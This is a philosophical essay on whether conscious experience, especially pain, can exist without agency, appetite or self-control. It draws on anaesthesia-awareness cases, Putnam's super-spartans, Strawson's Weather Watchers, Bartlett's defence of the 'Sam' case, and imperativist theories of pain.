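# Can Consciousness Exist Without Agency, Appetite or the Ability to Delay Gratification?

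## What is meant by sentience, agency, appetite and self-control

A creature is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that creature. People and the animals they know best also move about and seek food and drink, and some can wait for a larger reward. Philosophers and neurologists disagree about whether experience depends on any of these capacities or merely occurs alongside them in familiar cases. Pain and hunger are the usual test cases because both seem to push a creature to act.

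In 2008 Donna Penner, a 44-year-old Canadian, went into hospital for an exploratory laparoscopy, in which the surgeon operates through small cuts in the abdomen. The general anaesthetic failed, but the muscle relaxant still paralysed her. According to her account in the BBC's *Waking up under the surgeon's knife*, she felt the first incision and tried to sit up but could not. She could not open her eyes or produce tears either. Her heart rate climbed to 148 beats a minute. Three times she managed to twitch a foot, and each time someone put a hand on it to still it. The operation lasted about an hour and a half. Afterwards she told the surgeon what he had said about her organs during the operation, and he confirmed it.

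Penner's pain evidently did not depend on her being able to cry out or get away from the scalpel. But she was still desperate for the ordeal to end, tried to move, and prayed and sang to herself to keep her mind occupied. It is less clear whether her pain would have continued if she had also lost the ability to try, then to want, and then to turn her thoughts elsewhere, or whether it would have stopped at one of those losses.

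### Consciousness and sentience

"Sentience" has at least three uses, which the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes in *Sentience and Moral Status*. Some writers use it to mean consciousness in general, others only experience that feels good or bad, and a few responsiveness to stimuli, with or without experience, which would include a plant that turns towards the light. Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, uses the second sense, defining a sentient being as one that can have experiences with valence, the property of feeling good or bad. David DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, uses the same sense in different words, and "sentience" has that sense from here on. Consciousness is broader, since a being whose experiences all felt neutral would be conscious but not sentient.

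The dispute is about "conscious" in the sense of having experiences. Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes experience from access-consciousness, the availability of a mental state for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. If "conscious" meant available for guiding action, consciousness would be tied to agency by definition, and no evidence from patients would be needed to establish the link.

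In Birch's account, pain has a sensory side, which places the injury somewhere in the body, and an affective side, which is its badness. The two may occur separately. For example, some people with sepsis describe a feeling of impending doom that has no location. Philosophers disagree about what this badness, or negative valence, is. On one view it is a raw quality of the experience, and on another the experience represents something as bad for the person who has it. A third view treats it as a kind of command, roughly "less of this". Unlike the raw-quality view, the command view already makes something like a push towards change part of the pain, though commands can go unobeyed.

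### Grades of agency

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals through action. Its most visible form is bodily movement, which Penner had almost entirely lost.

A person can try to move without moving. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project* describes the case of Sandra, who woke during an orthodontic operation at the age of twelve and could not move. She tried hard to move her eyes, then her toes, then every other muscle in turn. On a later attempt she managed to move an arm and punched the surgeon in the face. Attempts to move or speak by an awake but paralysed patient would be expected to raise activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles, according to *Machines, mathematics, and modules*, a review of ways to monitor pain under anaesthesia.

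A person can intend and plan without making any effort at the time. Someone lying still at night may intend to complain to the hospital in the morning. Sandra tried to move her eyes first because she had seen films in which a paralysed patient finally manages to blink, so she was reasoning about means and ends while unable to move.

Directing one's own thoughts needs no muscles. Examples include Penner's silent singing and doing a sum in one's head, but not a tune that keeps running through someone's mind against their will.

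These grades of agency can occur separately. A newborn kicks but presumably does not plan, and Sandra was able to plan while she was unable to kick. Cases of paralysis therefore test only whether consciousness requires bodily movement. Someone who thinks pain requires agency, in the sense of trying or controlling attention, can accept Penner's whole story.

### Appetite and delay of gratification

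Ordinary talk of hunger does not distinguish between a bodily need, a feeling and a desire. The need is a shortage of energy or nutrients, and a body can have it without any feeling. A patient in the deepest coma still needs food. The feeling of hunger is an unpleasant experience. Birch groups it with thirst and breathlessness as a bodily state that is partly affective, as pain is. The desire to eat motivates a person to seek food. It often follows the feeling, but either can occur without the other. People want dessert when they are full, and someone with a fever may feel very hungry and still not want to eat.

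"Appetite" here means any state that moves a creature towards food, drink or another good, whether or not the creature feels it. This includes wanting without pleasure, which Chalmers defends on two grounds. First, neuroscientists distinguish "wanting", which is motivation, from "liking", which is enjoyment, and argue that either can occur alone. Second, some desires seem to rest on a judgement that a goal is worth pursuing, not on a feeling. If he is right, a creature could have appetite without sentience. Whether it could have sentience without appetite is a separate and harder question.

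Delay of gratification means passing up a smaller reward now to get a larger one later, as when a child leaves one sweet on the plate because an adult has promised two. Waiting because the cupboard is locked does not count. Self-control is broader, since it also covers holding still for an injection or not scratching a rash, where the aim need not be a bigger reward. A creature may fail to delay gratification because it has no grasp of the later reward, because it cares little about it, or because it prefers the later reward but cannot resist the smaller one.

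Delaying gratification requires appetite and some agency, because a creature has to want something and choose to wait for it. A single being that felt pain while wanting nothing would therefore show that feeling requires neither appetite nor the ability to delay gratification. A creature that feels but cannot delay gratification would not show that feeling is possible without appetite, because it may still want a great deal.

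### Three claims about feeling and action

The statement that feeling depends on action is ambiguous, and evidence for one reading often passes for evidence for another.

On the constitutive reading, a capacity to act is part of what a feeling is, so the feeling could not exist without it. Alva Noë (2006) holds this kind of view about perception in *Precis of Action in perception*. He argues that perceptual experience gets its content from the perceiver's bodily skills, and that what people perceive depends on what they do, know how to do or are ready to do. Kenneth Aizawa (2019), in *Is perceiving bodily action?*, argues that research on paralysis strongly challenges the bolder thesis that perceiving simply is bodily action. Paralysis is weaker evidence against a thesis about readiness, because a skill is a disposition, which can exist even when nothing triggers it, and a person under a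 muscle relaxant may keep the skill while being unable to use it.

The causal claim concerns origins, either in a species' evolution or in an individual's development. DeGrazia supposes that the capacity for pain, if it gave animals any advantage, evolved to help them avoid harm. In a 1963 experiment on development, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in darkness except for a couple of hours a day, when one kitten walked around a lit room while another, harnessed to it, rode in a cradle. The passive kitten later could not guide its paws by sight and ignored a visual cliff, an apparent drop. Jesse Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, doubts that the passive kitten's visual experience was abnormal, since it walked around and responded to objects, and he adds that nobody replicated the study. He also argues that even if normal sight requires movement to develop,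 that would not make movement part of seeing. He compares this to a motion-sensitive lamp, which lights when and only when something moves, though its light is not made of movement.

The evidential claim concerns how others can tell whether a creature is sentient. To judge whether an animal feels pain, DeGrazia looks partly at its behaviour, including whether it guards an injured limb, learns to avoid what hurt it, or trades one need against another, as a rat does when it takes an electric shock to reach water it desperately needs. He grants that a creature with complex unconscious processing could in principle do all of this and feel nothing.

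Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, explains why evidence of this sort should not be turned into a definition. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms. Once they found the virus, they could say that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio, and that others had had it with none of the textbook signs. The disease was the cause of the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. In his view, pain is likewise the cause of wincing and groaning. People may need pain behaviour to learn to talk about pain, but that does not make the behaviour necessary for pain to exist. His target was logical behaviourism, the doctrine that statements about the mind can be translated into statements about actual and possible behaviour. The claim that a mental state consists at least partly in some inner readiness to act does not depend on such a translation, so it needs a separate answer.

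Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false, as three imaginary cases of a burnt hand show. In the first, the pain consists partly in a readiness to pull away, but that readiness arose by genetic accident, not through anything the person or any ancestor did, and doctors can detect the pain with a scanner. Only the constitutive claim is true here. In the second, the capacity for pain spread because ancestors who felt burns pulled away from fires, but an operation has removed all of the patient's readiness to pull away, and a scanner shows that the pain continues. Here only the causal claim is true. In the third, action plays no part in what the pain is or how it arose, but there is no scanner and a groan is the only evidence of pain, so only the evidential claim is true.

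Most of the dramatic cases are relevant to the constitutive claim but not the causal one. Penner, for example, had moved freely for 44 years before that operation, so her case cannot show that someone who had never moved would have come to feel pain.

### What a dissociation can prove

A dissociation is a case in which a person loses one capacity and keeps another. A single clear case of feeling without agency would refute the claim that feeling requires agency. A case of action without feeling would show only that agency does not guarantee feeling.

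More is needed to show that two capacities rest on separate systems. Martin Davies's *Double Dissociation* discusses a 1955 example from the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, in which damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, that may mean only that sight is more vulnerable. Teuber therefore wanted a double dissociation, which also requires a patient with damage elsewhere who can tell things apart by sight but not by touch. He called this conclusive proof. Davies disagrees and treats separate systems as the best available explanation, which a better one may replace. Nick Chater's *How much can we learn from double dissociations?* adds to the doubt with an example in which two tasks share almost all of their machinery.

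It is hard in practice to establish that a capacity is really absent, as the word "clean" requires. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Thomas Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in laboratory experiments on stimuli that influence people who seem not to notice them. A zero reading on a measure of awareness shows that awareness is absent only if the measure responds to every change in awareness, however small. They compare an ordinary measure to a barometer that sometimes sticks until someone knocks on the glass.

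Asking a patient to squeeze a hand or open their eyes is an indirect test of consciousness, and it can fail when the patient is paralysed. Birch describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could later communicate through a keyboard, she reported that she had wondered why she did not eat, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain when staff suctioned her mouth. *Comfort in palliative sedation (Compas)* reports that several studies found at least minimal signs of awareness in about 40% of patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. It adds that clinicians may also mistake people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost wholly paralysed, for unconscious.

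The more likely a person would be to respond if they felt something, the stronger the evidence that a missing response means they feel nothing. A healthy sleeper's failure to react to a pinprick is therefore good evidence, but the stillness of a patient under a full dose of muscle relaxant is no evidence at all, because the patient would lie still either way. Silence is not a sign of feeling either, and some unresponsive patients surely feel nothing.

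## Whether an experience depends on what it can cause

### The functional necessity thesis

Functionalism provides much of the support for the claim that a capacity to act is part of what a feeling is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism, a state counts as a particular type of mental state because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to. A familiar comparison is the mousetrap, which can be made of wood, wire or glue as long as it catches mice. Pain's role is roughly to result from injury and to cause a wish for relief, a search for ways to get it, and wincing and complaint.

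Gary Bartlett, in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, separates two claims within functionalism. One is that a state with the right role is enough for an experience. Critics have attacked this claim at length by imagining systems that have the role and feel nothing. The other, the functional necessity thesis, is that nobody can have a given type of experience without a state that has a certain type of role. Only the necessity thesis bears on whether a creature could feel without being able to act. Bartlett treats it as a claim about what the laws of nature allow. If they allow a pain without its usual role, any stronger claim, such as the claim that such a pain is inconceivable, is also false.

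Philosophers who reject functionalism often still accept the necessity thesis. Bartlett's examples include Georges Rey, who thinks experience requires the right role and something more, and Michael Tye, who holds that an experience must be "poised" to affect beliefs and desires. Peter Carruthers's theory requires a conscious experience to be disposed to cause a thought about itself. Some general theories of consciousness also seem to imply the thesis. David Papineau lists some that identify consciousness with operations in a "global workspace", which shares information among many systems in the brain, or with competition for the control of action.

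These theories require different effects. Someone who cannot move but can still form beliefs and desires satisfies Tye's condition, and Carruthers's condition requires only a disposition to have a certain thought. A counterexample to a theory therefore has to remove the particular effects that the theory requires.

One objection to the thesis is that people sometimes have faint, distinctive twinges with no typical cause or effect. Bartlett finds this unconvincing, and even if it were correct, we could infer little from it about pain and hunger, which have obvious effects.

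### Super-spartans

Putnam tried to show that pain can exist without the behaviour that usually accompanies it. He imagined a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They do not scream, flinch or sweat, though they may mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. They dislike pain as much as anyone does and admit that suppressing these signs takes a great effort of will, but they do it for ideological reasons.

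A behaviourist could reply that the children of this community still cry, and that their crying justifies ascribing pain to the species. Putnam therefore supposes that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing the creed, so they never cry either. Then one adult gives up the creed, begins to wince and groan, and reports that his pains are no more intense than the ones he used to hide. The behaviourist's view implies that this one man's behaviour justifies ascribing pain to the whole species, and that doing so would have been unjustified had he never lived, which Putnam thinks is absurd.

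In the last version, the "super-super-spartans" have stopped talking about pain as well and pretend not to know the word. One of them may still think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concludes that if this story is coherent, someone's being in pain does not by itself imply anything about behaviour, not even about how people in pain normally behave.

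An outsider could not tell these people by their behaviour from people who had never felt pain, and some behaviourists would call the story meaningless for that reason. Putnam replies that there could be other evidence. Suppose scientists could decode waves from human brains into unspoken thoughts, and the same code turned the waves from super-super-spartans into coherent complaints about pain. Because chance does not produce coherent English, the scientists could infer that the super-super-spartans feel pain. Astronomers similarly infer from lines in the solar spectrum that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has tested heated cadmium there. Further evidence could overturn the conclusion about pain, as it could any scientific conclusion.

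Putnam's super-spartans have lost very little agency. They lack only the outward expression of pain, which they suppress through extraordinary self-control. A super-super-spartan with a burnt hand wants the pain to stop, thinks about his family's honour and tries not to cry out. Putnam allows that there may be logical reasons why a creature in pain must want to avoid it. He insists only that desires are not behaviour. A functionalist can accept all of this, and so can someone who thinks of pain as a command.

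### Dispositions that never show

Philosophers sympathetic to behaviourism reply that a disposition can exist without ever showing itself. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), imagines a planet called PureWater, whose inhabitants want to keep their one patch of water clean. Membranes enclose any object dropped into the water, and beams knock stray molecules back into place, so sugar cubes never dissolve there. Solubility is still a disposition to dissolve, because dispositions show themselves only when nothing interferes. The wish to hide pain interferes with groaning just as the membranes interfere with dissolving. Schwitzgebel holds a dispositional account of belief and other attitudes, but not of pain.

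A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post worried that this reply could excuse anything, since any counterexample can be put down to interference. Schwitzgebel answers that it is reasonable to set aside a class of cases as abnormal when the general account is useful for the rest. For the super-spartans there is a better answer, because Putnam specifies what the interference is and describes the convert groaning once it goes away.

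*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* adds that behaviourists have usually claimed only that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, and rarely that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. Rowland Stout defends a view of this sort in *Behaviourism*. He says that super-spartans would scream and writhe if they had no reason not to, and that a patient paralysed by a drug during surgery would scream if able.

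Stout admits that a creature in pain with no disposition to pained behaviour would be a real problem for him, but he doubts that there could be one. He argues that calling a pain unbearable means that one cannot bear it stoically, which is a fact about how one is disposed to behave, so a creature with no such disposition could not have unbearable pain. Since he takes pain to be the state that is unbearable in its extreme forms, he suggests that the creature might have no pain at all. But Putnam's super-super-spartan calls his pain intolerable while bearing it in silence, and we understand him. He means that it is dreadful and that he badly wants it to end. If "unbearable" can mean that, Stout's argument ties pain to wanting rather than to behaviour.

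### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagined creatures with no disposition to behave, called the Weather Watchers. In Stout's retelling, they have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and a lasting interest in the weather, but are incapable of any behaviour in the ordinary sense. They moved about when they were young, then gradually took root and stopped moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions a more extreme possibility from the same book, creatures that can only feel and have never been able to act.

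A Weather Watcher that dreads hail has no hidden disposition to run for shelter, whereas a super-spartan would run if it stopped valuing stillness. Strawson's thought experiment therefore removes both bodily movement and readiness to move, but it leaves mental action in place because it concerns only overt, public behaviour. In *Whimsical Desires*, Tony Milligan (2007) points out that Strawson is not concerned with the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher has wants, and it may still be able to turn its thoughts from the cold to the clouds.

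Most people can imagine sitting still, watching the sky and feeling glad that the rain has stopped. Stout accepts that a behaviourist has to explain why this could not be a creature's whole way of life. But the exercise is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who imagine not moving may be including their own readiness to get up, which Strawson's Weather Watchers are supposed to lack. According to Stout, Strawson concedes that his examples beg the question against behaviourists. The examples make it sound odd to deny that such creatures are possible, but they do not prove the denial false.

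Strawson is confident in the story because he defines a mental being as one capable of experience, whatever it does. He says openly that he is expounding an intuition. He also links desire mainly to pleasure, so that wanting sunshine is above all being disposed to feel pleased if it comes and unhappy if it does not. In *Wanting and Affect*, Neil Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers example refutes the idea that wanting is basically a disposition to act, but he finds little argument for Strawson's own account of desire.

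A person may want something only while unsure of getting it and lose interest once the matter is settled. This is a problem for Strawson's account of desire, because that person is not disposed to be pleased on learning that the desire will come true. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Declan Smithies proposes instead that to desire something is to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it, or to be disposed to. On this view, Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* desires Demetrius's love in that she enjoys the thought of it, even though she is miserable that he does not love her. If Smithies is right, desire is still a disposition, but one to feel rather than to act, so a rooted creature could long for sunshine without being disposed to do anything about it. Desire would also depend on feeling, since a creature incapable of pleasure or displeasure could not want anything, but this does not settle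 whether feeling depends on desire.

### Desires without dispositions to act

The theory these philosophers reject is still the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In its usual form, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone who craves a mango must be disposed to go to the shop for one, other things being equal, but need not actually go. The theory is hard to reconcile with desires that no action could fulfil, such as the desire never to have been born, or the desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Its defenders say either that these are wishes rather than desires, or that the disposition exists even though a reasonable person is unlikely to act on it.

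Milligan tries to show that some of them are real desires with no disposition behind them. He sets aside grief because longing for the dead, though it cannot bring them back, usually disposes the bereaved to act in other ways. His example is a man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants the substance to be water. Milligan says this desire has a "borrowed seriousness". The man cannot do anything to make the substance water, and because he does not care about the matter for its own sake, he is not even disposed to pace about in frustration.

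A defender of the action-based theory will say that the man would act if he believed that some action would help. Whether this means he already has a disposition to act depends on which conditions can trigger a disposition. Without limits on these triggers, anyone could have a disposition to do almost anything. Milligan's example is the disposition to create universes whenever one is transformed into a deity with that power.

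Strawson holds that a disposition's trigger cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals that make up a human body would be disposed to applaud at the opera, provided someone first assembled it into a person. Milligan adds that the trigger cannot include a change in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would bring about a desired outcome. He argues that without some such rule Gandhi had a disposition to commit mass murder, because he would have tried to do it if he had come to think it desirable and the occasion right. In Milligan's view, a person who would act only after such a change has at most a disposition to acquire a disposition. Some of Strawson's critics call this distinction a quibble, but Milligan replies that it matters in ethics because we blame a murderous character more than a merely corruptible one.

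The Gandhi example supports only half of Milligan's rule. To become a murderer, Gandhi would have had to change what he valued. The man who wants the substance to be water would have to change only his belief about means, not what he wants. The action-based theory defines desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes will help, so the actions a desire leads to are supposed to depend on beliefs about means. A rule that forbids this dependence assumes the theory is false without showing that it is.

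Even if Milligan is right, his example is very different from hunger, because a hungry person nearly always has some idea of what would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Timothy Schroeder's theory that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive a certain kind of learning from rewards. On this theory, a creature unable by nature to move or feel could still have desires.

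Strawson's limit on triggers also makes it harder to say what the Weather Watchers lack. Suppose someone gave a Weather Watcher legs, and it walked out of the hail. If the legs turned it into an agent, it had no disposition to walk before. But Milligan counts a paralysed person as an agent who keeps dispositions that the body cannot carry out, and a creature that moved when young and then took root looks like a paralysed one. Whether it kept a disposition to walk depends on whether it still has the inner machinery for trying to move. A better test would remove some of that machinery and leave the rest of the creature unchanged.

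### The case of Sam

Michael Antony described such a test in 1994, and Bartlett sets it out in detail. At time t1, a man called Sam begins to feel pain because a brain region that realizes pain becomes active. That region sends a signal towards another region, which plans actions and would set Sam thinking about where to find some aspirin. At t2, when the signal is halfway there, an imaginary technology disables the planning region. The pain region remains active as before, and the planning region had not yet done anything in response to the pain. But activity in the pain region can no longer cause any planning. If the power to cause planning is a necessary part of the role of pain, then Sam's pain stops at t2.

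Antony's argument works for any two sets of brain regions, provided that signals pass between them and one set can fail while the other keeps working. It therefore doesn't matter that pain involves a network including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, or that planning also involves several regions. The technology is not wholly fanciful, since doctors can already shut down one hemisphere temporarily by injecting sodium amobarbital into the carotid artery, which they do to find out which side handles language and memory. Bartlett knows of no studies showing that people with damage to the frontal areas used in planning lose the ability to feel pain, though he grants that such patients would be a poor test because nobody knows exactly which regions would have to fail.

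A functionalist could object that pain has many effects and surely does not stop when it loses one of them. Antony replies that the technology can disable as many regions as the functionalist considers necessary.

The functionalist could also compare Sam to a fragile vase in bubble-wrap. Perhaps Sam's pain region is still disposed to cause planning, just as the vase is still fragile, although something now prevents it. Antony answers that this would make roles far too easy to fill. The temperature of a cup of coffee would also be disposed to cause planning, since it would do so if someone wired the cup to the right equipment, and then it too could be a pain. Antony's answer seems right if the technology destroys the planning region. It is less clear if a drug only silences the region for a few minutes, because it is hard to explain in more basic terms how blocking a disposition differs from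 removing it, as Smithies notes, following Schroeder. The case is therefore most convincing when the damage is permanent.

To show that Sam would still be in pain, Antony relies on the intuition that interfering with an idle part of a system cannot change what the system is experiencing at that moment. Bartlett shares the intuition but thinks functionalists have a principled reason to reject it. Functionalists distinguish a pain's core realizer, here the activity in the pain region, from its total realizer, which also includes the surrounding conditions that give that activity its role. One of those conditions is that the planning region is ready to respond. On this view, disabling the planning region destroys part of the total realizer and so ends the pain, even though the region was idle. A woman can become a widow while she is asleep because her husband has died abroad, without anything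 in her changing, and functionalists think pain is likewise a matter of relations. The two sides are then left with opposing intuitions and nothing to decide between them.

### Bartlett's repair

A pain does not seem much like widowhood, though. A woman may be widowed for weeks before she hears of it, whereas someone attending to a severe pain could be expected to notice at once if it vanished. Bartlett makes this thought into a principle, the Constraint on Experiential Change, and adds two details to the case. Sam's pain is making him grimace, and he will go on grimacing until it eases. The planning region plays no part in producing the grimace. The argument then runs as follows:

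1. If a person is attending to an experience, a change in it immediately causes a change in what that person is disposed to think, feel or do (the Constraint).
2. So if Sam's pain ended, his grimace would very probably stop at once.
3. Disabling the planning region cannot make his grimace stop at once.
4. So disabling the planning region does not end his pain, and he is still in pain after t2.

Premise 3 is plausible because a grimace is not planned. Bartlett compares Sam to a car. Braking involves the pedal, the pads and wheels that can slow down, but pressing the pedal still switches on the tail-lights if someone takes the wheels off. A functionalist might insist that the total realizer of pain includes only what can influence every typical effect of pain, including the grimace. That would exclude the planning region, but it might also exclude everything else outside the pain region. A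 pain might then need only activity in that region, whatever it causes. Bartlett points out that this defense of the necessity thesis would end up abandoning it.

The Constraint, premise 1, rests on everyday observation. People can tell a doctor how bad a pain is, and when it eases they relax or say so. In a well-known experiment, people counting the passes in a basketball video failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. They were not attending to the gorilla and may not have experienced it at all, so the result is not a counterexample to the Constraint. Super-spartans who have trained themselves not even to think about their pain are not a counterexample either. Bartlett says that either they are not attending to the pain, or they still have dispositions to think about it and have learned not to exercise them.

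The weakest step is from the Constraint to premise 2. Pains ordinarily end because activity in the pain region dies down, which also stops the grimace that the activity drives. Sam's pain is supposed to end while the activity in the pain region stays the same. A functionalist can say that Sam keeps grimacing because the activity causing the grimace continues, and that we can't infer anything about his case from the ordinary ones. They can add that Sam's dispositions did change at t2, since he lost the disposition to plan. This does not quite satisfy the Constraint, which requires the change in experience to cause a change in dispositions and not the other way round, but it makes Sam look like a less clear violation.

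Bartlett replies that if something other than pain keeps Sam's face screwed up after t2, then either it was doing so all along or it took over at t2. In the first case, pain seems never to have caused grimaces, and a functionalist cannot welcome the idea that pain causes nothing. In the second, it is surprising that a painless state has exactly the same effects on Sam's face, and the functionalist would have to predict similar coincidences for sights, sounds and every other type of experience, in any number of people. Bartlett calls this a remarkably bold conjecture. The functionalist can explain the coincidence by the fact that the core realizer is unchanged, but on that explanation the core realizer causes most of what people ordinarily think pain causes.

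The functionalist faces a further difficulty because Sam could still sincerely say that it hurts after his planning region is disabled. Putnam observes that a person can hallucinate a pink elephant but not a pain, because anyone who cannot tell their situation apart from being in pain is in pain. If that is right and Sam notices no difference at t2, he is still in pain. This is a strong reason to deny that the ability to plan for relief is part of what pain is.

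The argument becomes weaker as the technology disables more. The technology would have to disable whatever turns pain into beliefs and desires for the argument to work against Tye, and whatever produces thoughts about the pain for it to work against Carruthers. Sam could then no longer notice or report anything about his pain. He would only grimace, which is poor evidence of feeling. If the technology disabled the grimace too, premises 2 and 3 would have no effect left to refer to. Bartlett concludes that no functional role is necessary for any experience, but his argument supports a more modest claim, that pain can lose many of its usual effects, one at a time or several together, as long as some effect remains that is good evidence of pain.

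In the original case, Sam loses more than the super-spartans do, because he loses planning and the intentions that come from it. He may still want relief and try to pull away from whatever is hurting him. The Constraint also applies only while he is attending to his pain. He need not control his attention, since a bad pain holds it whether he likes it or not, but Bartlett's argument cannot show that pain would survive the loss of attention altogether.

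### Roles fixed by biological history

One kind of functionalism can accept that Sam is still in pain. Teleofunctionalists define a state's role by its biological function, roughly what it evolved to do, rather than by what it can cause now. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, activity in Sam's pain region could still have the function of prompting him to seek relief after the technology has cut all its connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar theories of desire, including one by Ruth Millikan, on which a desire has the function of producing action whether or not it disposes anyone to act.

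Bartlett mentions this reply in a footnote and doubts that anyone would want to make it. If a brain region's history alone determines its role, then a surgeon could remove Sam's pain region, keep it alive in a jar and stimulate it, and there would be pain in the jar. Functionalists usually find this unacceptable, because they hold that a mental state depends on its place in a larger system. A teleofunctionalist could avoid it by requiring some working connections as well as the right history, but then Antony could describe a case in which those connections are disabled.

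The theory also makes present feeling depend on the distant past. Weather Watchers whose ancestors fled from hail could dread it, but a second group, identical cell for cell but formed by accident, could not. On a strict version of the theory, the imaginary person whose readiness to pull away a burnt hand arose by genetic accident would feel no pain, even while flinching, complaining and asking for ice.

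## Theories on which feeling exists to guide action

Functionalists define pain by a network of causes and effects. Other philosophers use just one of those effects, that pain gets a creature to do something, to explain what pain is or why it feels bad. Some psychologists use the same effect to explain why creatures came to have feelings at all. These theories connect feeling closely with action, but under most of them a creature needs much less than the ability to act in order to suffer.

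### Pain as a command

Imperativism is the view that pain, or its unpleasantness, consists in a command. Barlassina and Hayward (2019) explain the idea in *More of me! Less of me!* by comparing the statement "Ben is closing the door" with the order "Ben, close the door!" The statement is true or false, and a listener who accepts it forms a belief. The order is neither true nor false, but Ben can satisfy it by closing the door, and accepting it motivates him to do so. Philosophers usually model experiences on statements, so that seeing a tomato is like learning that there is a tomato, but imperativists model pain on orders. This would explain why a toothache moves people to act without any further desire, whereas seeing an apple moves them to reach for it only if they want one.

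The philosopher Colin Klein holds the purest form of the view, on which a pain is nothing but a command to protect part of the body. In 2015 he gave the general form of these commands as "Keep B from E (with priority P)!" (quoted in Coninx 2020, *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action*). The pain of a broken ankle, for example, is a command to keep the ankle (B) from bearing weight (E). The location of the pain corresponds to B, its aching quality to E, and its intensity to the urgency, P. The person can comply by limping, using crutches or staying in bed, but does not first have to work out whether the ankle needs protecting.

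Pain in Klein's sense need not feel bad. In *Pain vs Suffering* he gives the example of sitting in a chair, feeling a slight pain in the buttock and shifting position. The pain motivates the movement, but there is no obvious suffering. He treats suffering as a separate state that is directed at the pain itself and can motivate different behaviour. Pain in an ankle motivates a person to rest it, while suffering from that pain may lead them to take morphine so they can keep exercising, which may worsen the injury. Klein suggests, more tentatively, that suffering is also a command, in this case to get rid of the sensation.

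Manolo Martínez connects commands with sentience more directly, arguing in *Imperative Transparency* (2021) that the unpleasantness of a pain is itself a command to repair or prevent damage to the body.

### Commands that nobody can obey

In an early version of his theory, Klein held that pains are prohibitions on using the painful body part. Maura Tumulty objected that some pains occur where the sufferer can do nothing. Kidney stones hurt terribly, but nobody can control a kidney at will, so it is unclear what that pain could prohibit. Phantom pain, which an amputee feels in a missing limb, seems an even harder case for the theory because there is no limb to move or protect.

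Klein changed his theory partly for this reason, replacing prohibitions on movement with commands to protect, since people can protect an organ they cannot move. The change does not help with the amputee, who has no hand to protect. In *Imperativism*, Klein replies that a command can make sense even if nobody can obey it. People sometimes receive orders they know to be impossible and feel moved to try anyway, which his friends who served in the army describe as one of the nastier features of boot camp. He agrees that there would be a problem if the pain's content were that one ought to protect the hand, because people are commonly assumed to have a duty to do only what they can, but commands carry no such condition. He thinks impossible commands may also help explain the particular harm of chronic pain.

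This reply covers Donna Penner's pain on the operating table. Her pain would be a command to get her abdomen away from the scalpel, and it would still be a command even though she could not obey it. Some commands do not require movement. A paralysed patient with a broken ankle obeys the command to keep weight off it just by lying there, and the ankle may still ache. Tumulty herself pointed out that resting an ankle does not stop the pain the way scratching stops an itch.

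The recruit in the army example, however, can make sense of an impossible order because he obeys possible ones all day, and he responds to the impossible one by trying. A boulder cannot be given an order at all, even if someone shouts "Stand up!" at it. Klein's reply therefore shows that pain does not require the ability to obey the particular command, but not that something unable to follow any command, or even to try, could receive one.

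Klein thinks that people respond to the body's commands because they accept its authority, and that they accept its authority because they care about their bodies. In pain asymbolia, a result of brain damage in which patients report pain but seem indifferent to it, he thinks the patients have stopped caring. The commands continue but no longer motivate them, much as people ignore the decrees of a king they have overthrown. If so, someone can be in pain without any motivation to heed it, though this leaves open whether that person suffers.

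One reader of Klein's post doubted that pain resembles an order from an authority. A soldier who decides that an officer had no right to give an order stops feeling bound by it, but a man running from a wolf keeps limping even if he is certain he should ignore his ankle. Pain therefore seems more like a shove out of a plane than an order to jump. Klein answers that care for the body comes before reflection, and that there are good biological reasons why people find it hard to reason themselves out of it. If the reader is right, Klein can no longer compare the amputee's pain to an order that is impossible to obey. But the pain would be no more mysterious, since one can push hard against something without moving it.

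### Whether each pain calls for a particular action

Klein's formula pairs each quality of pain with a type of protective action, but Coninx argues that the link is much looser. Someone who feels the sting of nettles pulls their hand away, and so does someone who feels fear on seeing a dangerous spider on their hand. Both movements protect the hand from injury. Sunburn makes people keep their arms from touching anything, and so does disgust at a filthy station toilet. If the protective action determined the content of the experience, fear and disgust would have the same content as pain. An imperativist could say that fear is a command to get away from the spider, not to do something with the hand. Coninx replies that one could equally describe the sting as a command to get away from the nettles.

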